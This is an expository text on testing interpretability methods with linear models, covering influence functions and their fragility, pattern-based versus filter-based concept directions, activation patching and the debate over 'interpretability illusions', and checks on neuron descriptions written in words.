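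Trained networks should come last, because they are the hardest to interpret. The linear and nonlinear versions of a task should have the same number of features, the same signal strength and similar accuracy. Neither Katakam's datasets nor the tetromino images meet all these conditions. Researchers should change the inputs and check that the network responds according to the rule. The right answer should change from one input to the next, and the comparison should include an edge detector and a single fixed map. Researchers should tune a method's settings on different tasks from the ones they use to score it.

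Researchers also need to compare many methods to learn whether linear results predict nonlinear ones. With five methods, a rank correlation of 0.8 or more arises by chance about 7% of the time. With sixteen, a correlation of 0.43 or more is rarer than that. But the methods must differ enough to count separately, and three versions of SHAP scored almost the same in most of Clark and colleagues' tests.

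## Linear checks for training-data influence, concept directions and activation patching

Besides scoring input features, researchers explain networks by looking for the training examples behind a prediction, or for the place inside the network that represents a concept or carries out a step. Linear models can help check these explanations too, because we can still work out exactly what each method returns.

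### Removing a training example

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. For an ordinary linear regression, we can check the estimate by deleting the example and fitting the model again. This gives an undisputed right answer, which feature importance lacks. The estimate is useful because refitting without each example in turn would take a million fits for a dataset of a million examples.

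Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought this old statistical technique to machine learning. They calculate how the parameters $\theta$ respond to a tiny change in one example's weight in the training loss, then extrapolate to removing the example $z$ completely:

$$\theta_{-z} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z, \theta).$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss.

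In least-squares regression the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y - w \cdot x)^2$. Let $r = y - w \cdot x$ be the model's error on the example, and let $A = \sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. The gradient is then $-rx$ and the Hessian is $A/n$, so the estimated change in the weights is $-A^{-1}x\,r$.

For the exact change, start from the equations that the two fits satisfy. The original weights satisfy $Aw = \sum_i y_ix_i$, and the weights $w'$ fitted without the example satisfy $(A - xx^\top)w' = \sum_i y_ix_i - yx$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

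$$w' - w = -A^{-1}x\,r', \qquad r' = y - w' \cdot x.$$

This is the estimate with $r'$ in place of $r$, where $r'$ is the error of a model that never saw the example. The two errors are related by $r' = r + hr'$, where $h = x \cdot A^{-1}x$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example pulls the fit towards itself. Solving for $r'$ gives

$$w' - w = -\frac{A^{-1}x\,r}{1 - h}.$$

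The true change is therefore $1/(1 - h)$ times the estimate. It is 11% larger at $h = 0.1$ and twice as large at $h = 0.5$. For example, suppose the training data are nine zeros and a 10, and the model predicts their mean, which is 1. Each number has leverage 0.1. Removing the 10 lowers the prediction by 1, but the estimated drop is $(10 - 1)/10 = 0.9$.

The leverages add up to at most the number of weights, so their average is small when there are far more examples than weights. With 784 pixels and 55,000 images, it is at most about 0.014. Influence functions therefore fail the linear test, but the error is usually small, and dividing the estimate by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, corrects it.

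Influence estimates for a linear model can still have larger errors if the training loss isn't smooth. Koh and Liang trained a linear support vector machine, whose loss is $\max(0, 1 - s)$ for a score $s$, and their influence estimates were much too large. This loss consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero on both, however close an example is to the bend. When they smoothed the bend slightly before calculating influence, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

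In their logistic regression on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched retraining for the 500 examples with the largest estimated influence. In a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.86 for the top 100 examples, even though training had not converged.

They also used influence to find a fault that was hard to see from the model's weights. The model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, but its training data included only four children, three of whom had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. The feature for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

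### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) began with a network small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between influence estimates and retraining results was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for ResNet-50. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

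The ImageNet result may reflect the effects of retraining more than the quality of the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more epochs on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.68. A change that large could hide the effect of removing a single image, which should be small. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) therefore returned to models that meet the method's convexity assumptions, verified the estimates there, and examined the procedures researchers use to validate them.

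*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. The first arises because "retraining" can mean starting from scratch or continuing from the present parameters. Even a linear model can show the difference. If it is trained on two examples, $x = (1, 0)$ and $x = (0, 1)$, both with target 1, the fitted weights are $(1, 1)$. Without the second example, any weights $(1, t)$ fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero ends at $(1, 0)$, while continuing from $(1, 1)$ changes nothing. The influence estimate is also zero, because the model has no error on the removed example. Both examples have leverage 1, so the correction factor is infinite and can't correct the estimate. Networks with more parameters than training examples have the same problem.

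The second part comes from damping, a term that researchers add to the Hessian to make it invertible. Damping penalizes moving the parameters away from their current values.

The third part comes from stopping training early. Suppose training on the ten numbers stops when the prediction is 0.5. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is now $-(10 - 0.5)/10 = -0.95$. If we remove it and train to the end, the prediction falls to 0, a change of only $-0.5$. Finishing the training on all ten numbers would have raised the prediction by 0.5, so this change shows only half the effect of the removal. The estimate leaves out the effect of the extra training, which Bae and colleagues reasonably regard as a nuisance.

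The last two parts are errors in the ordinary sense. One comes from extrapolating from a tiny change to a full removal, which fully explains the factor $1/(1 - h)$ in least squares. The other comes from approximating $H^{-1}$.

Bae and colleagues then define a quantity that differs from the estimate only by these last two errors, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For squared error it is the set of parameters $\theta$ that minimises

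$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \big(f(\theta, x_i) - f(\theta^s, x_i)\big)^2 - \frac{1}{n}L(z, \theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta - \theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the present parameters and $\lambda$ is the damping. The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to the present ones, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the parameters from moving far. In a fully trained least-squares regression without damping, the minimum is exactly the refitted $w'$. The usual linear test therefore can't show whether a method estimates the PBRF or the result of retraining.

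In deep networks the two come apart. Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples from networks trained on handwritten digits, 20 for each network, and correlated the estimated changes in test loss with three standards:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | $-0.55$ | $0.22$ | $0.98$ |
| LeNet | $-0.19$ | $0.32$ | $0.93$ |
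| AlexNet | $-0.16$ | $0.51$ | $0.99$ |
| VGG-13 | $0.45$ | $-0.28$ | $0.98$ |
| ResNet-20 | $0.09$ | $0.02$ | $0.81$ |

With 20 examples, a correlation of at least 0.44 in either direction arises by chance about one time in twenty, so the first two columns show little beyond noise. The agreement with the PBRF is clear, but LeNet's rank correlation is only 0.52, so a few large effects may account for some of the agreement.

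Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are accurate, but not as predictions of what retraining without an example would do. They are good enough for finding mislabelled examples, a use the paper tested, but they don't help a patient who asks how a model would behave if it had never seen their medical record, because that is a question about retraining. The PBRF can test influence functions even though Bae and colleagues derived it from them, because it can be computed separately, by ordinary training on the modified objective, so the influence estimate could have failed to match it.

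Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents it as an answer to the poor performance of the original estimates. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which steers a model using examples weighted by influence, describes the damped estimate as the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true for a tiny change in an example's weight, but when a whole example is removed, the estimate still differs from the actual effect by the factor $1/(1 - h)$, even in a linear regression.

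### Directions for concepts

A layer of a network turns each image into a list of activations. To find a direction for a concept, such as a band-aid in photographs of skin, researchers usually train a linear classifier to separate the activations for images with band-aids from those for images without. They use the classifier's weight vector as the concept's direction. This vector is a filter, so it is good for detecting band-aids. But researchers also use it to estimate how the network would respond to more of the concept, which requires a pattern.

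Suppose a layer's two activations follow the earlier toy example, $a = t\,(1, 0) + e\,(1, 1)$, where $t$ is now 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if not, and $e$ is the brightness of the lighting. The filter is again $(1, -1)$ and the pattern $(1, 0)$. Since

$$(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1),$$

moving the activations along the filter adds two units of the concept and takes away one unit of lighting. If a later unit reads only the second activation, it responds to lighting and not to the concept. Its output nevertheless falls by 1, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the concept inhibits it.

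*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the pattern instead. When the concept is either present or absent, the pattern equals the average activations with the concept minus the average without it, so no classifier has to be trained.

They tested this on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 by adding known concepts to images. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a set of skin photographs, brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group, and generated cartoon birds in which a single part, such as a wing of a certain shape and colour, determined the class. Because they could make the same image with and without the concept, they could see how the concept changed the network's activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, and for all three datasets, the pattern was closer to this change than the filter was. The filter was better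 at separating images with the concept from images without it.

The first result was almost inevitable, since the standard is a difference in activations and the pattern is a difference in average activations. The standard is still the right one for measuring what adding the concept does. Outside such experiments, without paired images, the pattern can also include other differences between the groups. If most of the patients with band-aids are children, for example, the difference in averages also contains whatever distinguishes children's skin.

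The choice of direction also affects what researchers conclude about a network. A common test, TCAV, takes the dot product of the concept direction and the gradient of the output with respect to the activations, and reports how often the result is positive among images with the concept. A score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. The bird networks had to use the part that defined each class, so their scores should have been far from 0.5. With patterns, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks. With filters, only ResNet-18 reached that maximum distance, and the scores for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 were closer to 0.5. However, distance from 0.5 ignores the sign of the effect, so a direction that pointed exactly the wrong way would also reach the maximum.

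A harder test is whether the direction helps to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp, or to real band-aids, and used LRP to measure the share of relevance that fell on the object:

| Network and object | Before | Penalty along filter (SVM) | Penalty along pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, band-aid | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
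| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18, band-aid | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The pattern made a large difference only in VGG-16. These figures also depend on LRP, whose basic rule fails the pattern standard even for linear models. Accuracy is a more direct measure. When every test image had a timestamp, correction with the pattern raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73, while the filter raised it to 0.59. However, correction with the pattern lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. It also slightly lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on images with band-aids.

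So the lesson from linear models carries over to the hidden layers of deep networks, with gains that vary a lot between networks. But Pahde and colleagues recommend filters rather than patterns for systems that first detect which concepts an image contains and then classify the image from those concepts.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests what a part of a network does by replacing its activations with those from another input. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If we run the model on the Colosseum prompt but replace one component's activations with those from the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the model answers "Paris", that component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are.

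Researchers can also replace the activations along one direction only. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched state is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v \cdot h' - v \cdot h\big)\,v,$$

where $h$ is the state for the present input and $h'$ the state for the other one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a linear network to show how this can mislead. Its input is a single number $x$, its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first unit has no connection to the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. The third passes the input on.

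Take $x = 1$ and patch from $x' = 5$. Patching $h_3$ gives the state $(1, 0, 5)$ and the output 5, as expected. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone leaves the output at 1. Now patch along $(1, 1, 0)$, scaled to length 1. The state becomes

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),$$

and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has its full effect although it leaves $h_3$ alone. The difference between the two inputs shows up in $h_1$, and the patch copies half of it into $h_2$, which is normally silent.

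It helps to write the output as

$$2h_2 + h_3 = (h_1 + h_2) - (h_1 - h_2) + h_3 = x - x + x.$$

Patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes only the first of these three terms, so that term no longer cancels the second. We cannot tell from the network's outputs whether it "really" computes $x$ or $x - x + x$. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this example are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would make $(1, 1, 0)$ look like the unit that passes on the input. They argue that real networks have natural boundaries, since different components do different kinds of work.

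Their main experiment used GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The model has to supply the missing name, "Mary". They trained a direction to carry the information about which name came first, using a method called distributed alignment search. They did this in two places: the MLP in layer 8, a small fully connected network that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where more than 100% means that the preference reversed on average:

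| Location | Learned direction | Only the part later computation reads | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | $-8\%$ |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions do not affect its output. The learned direction relied on a component in these disconnected dimensions, as in the toy network. In the residual stream, removing the part of the direction that the relevant attention heads do not read made little difference.

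Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the same check would reject the right answer in the toy network. The output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, and the part of $h_3$'s direction that lies along them is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect.

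This calculation uses the shorter vector without scaling it to length 1. The same calculation for $(1, 1, 0)$ keeps 40%, so the supposed illusion does better than the intended answer. But Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the whole line that the vector spans, which requires length 1. With that scaling, both directions keep 100%, because in both cases the part that matters is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along the output weights always transfers the whole output. According to a footnote in the reply, scaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network it removes it. Neither version picks out $h_3$, so the objection to the check is right, though for a different reason.

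In their reply, Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 result. The patch in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue in their paper that several components usually share a task like this, so one that shifts the model's preference by half is important. The two groups agree on the facts. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, patching changed the answer in about 4% of cases in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream.

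The best evidence for calling the MLP direction an illusion comes from another experiment by Makelov and colleagues. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction that worked, and its effect was even stronger. A direction that exists whatever the weights are can't show what the MLP learned. It can still be used to control the model, so a successful patch is better evidence about how to control the network than about how it normally works. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, which later layers cannot bypass, and confirming the result by other means.

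Patching every component separately takes many runs of the model, so researchers often approximate the effect by multiplying the gradient of the output by the change in activations. This is exact for every possible patch only if the output is linear in the patched state. If the output is $\max(0, h)$ and the patch moves $h$ from $-1$ to 3, the true change is 3, but the gradient at $-1$ is zero, so the approximation gives 0. Saturation causes the same kind of error. The approximation is exact in the toy network, but an accurate estimate of a patch's effect doesn't make the patch a good explanation. For the patch along $(1, 1, 0)$, the approximation gives $(0, 2, 1) \cdot (2, 2, 0) = 4$, the full effect, so the same puzzle arises.

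### Descriptions in words

Some methods turn activations into text. In 2023, for example, researchers at OpenAI showed GPT-4 passages that activated individual neurons in GPT-2 XL and had it describe each neuron. No formula, linear or otherwise, gives a correct description to compare with, so the researchers gave GPT-4 each description, asked it to predict the neuron's activations on other passages, and compared the predictions with the real values.

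This check can miss what a unit does, because a description can be right about when the unit is active without describing its effect on the output. In the toy network, the description "this unit holds the input" predicts $h_1$ perfectly, but $h_1$ has no effect on the output. The description "this unit is always zero" is equally accurate for $h_2$, yet raising $h_2$ by 1 raises the output by 2.

This happens in language models too. Wu and colleagues cite a study of the GPT-4 descriptions in which neurons whose activations were strongly correlated with a concept could have little or no causal effect on tasks that used the concept. A description of when a neuron is active also may not hold in other datasets. Makelov and colleagues cite work on BERT in which the passages that activated a neuron most strongly suggested different meanings in different datasets.

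A description therefore needs at least two tests: predicting activations on new text from a different source, and changing the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies. When a method translates a whole internal state into text, researchers can also test it with a known answer, for instance by training a model to keep a word secret and checking whether the text contains that word. They should also run the method on activations from a model that was never taught the word, because if the word still appears, the method produced it by guessing.
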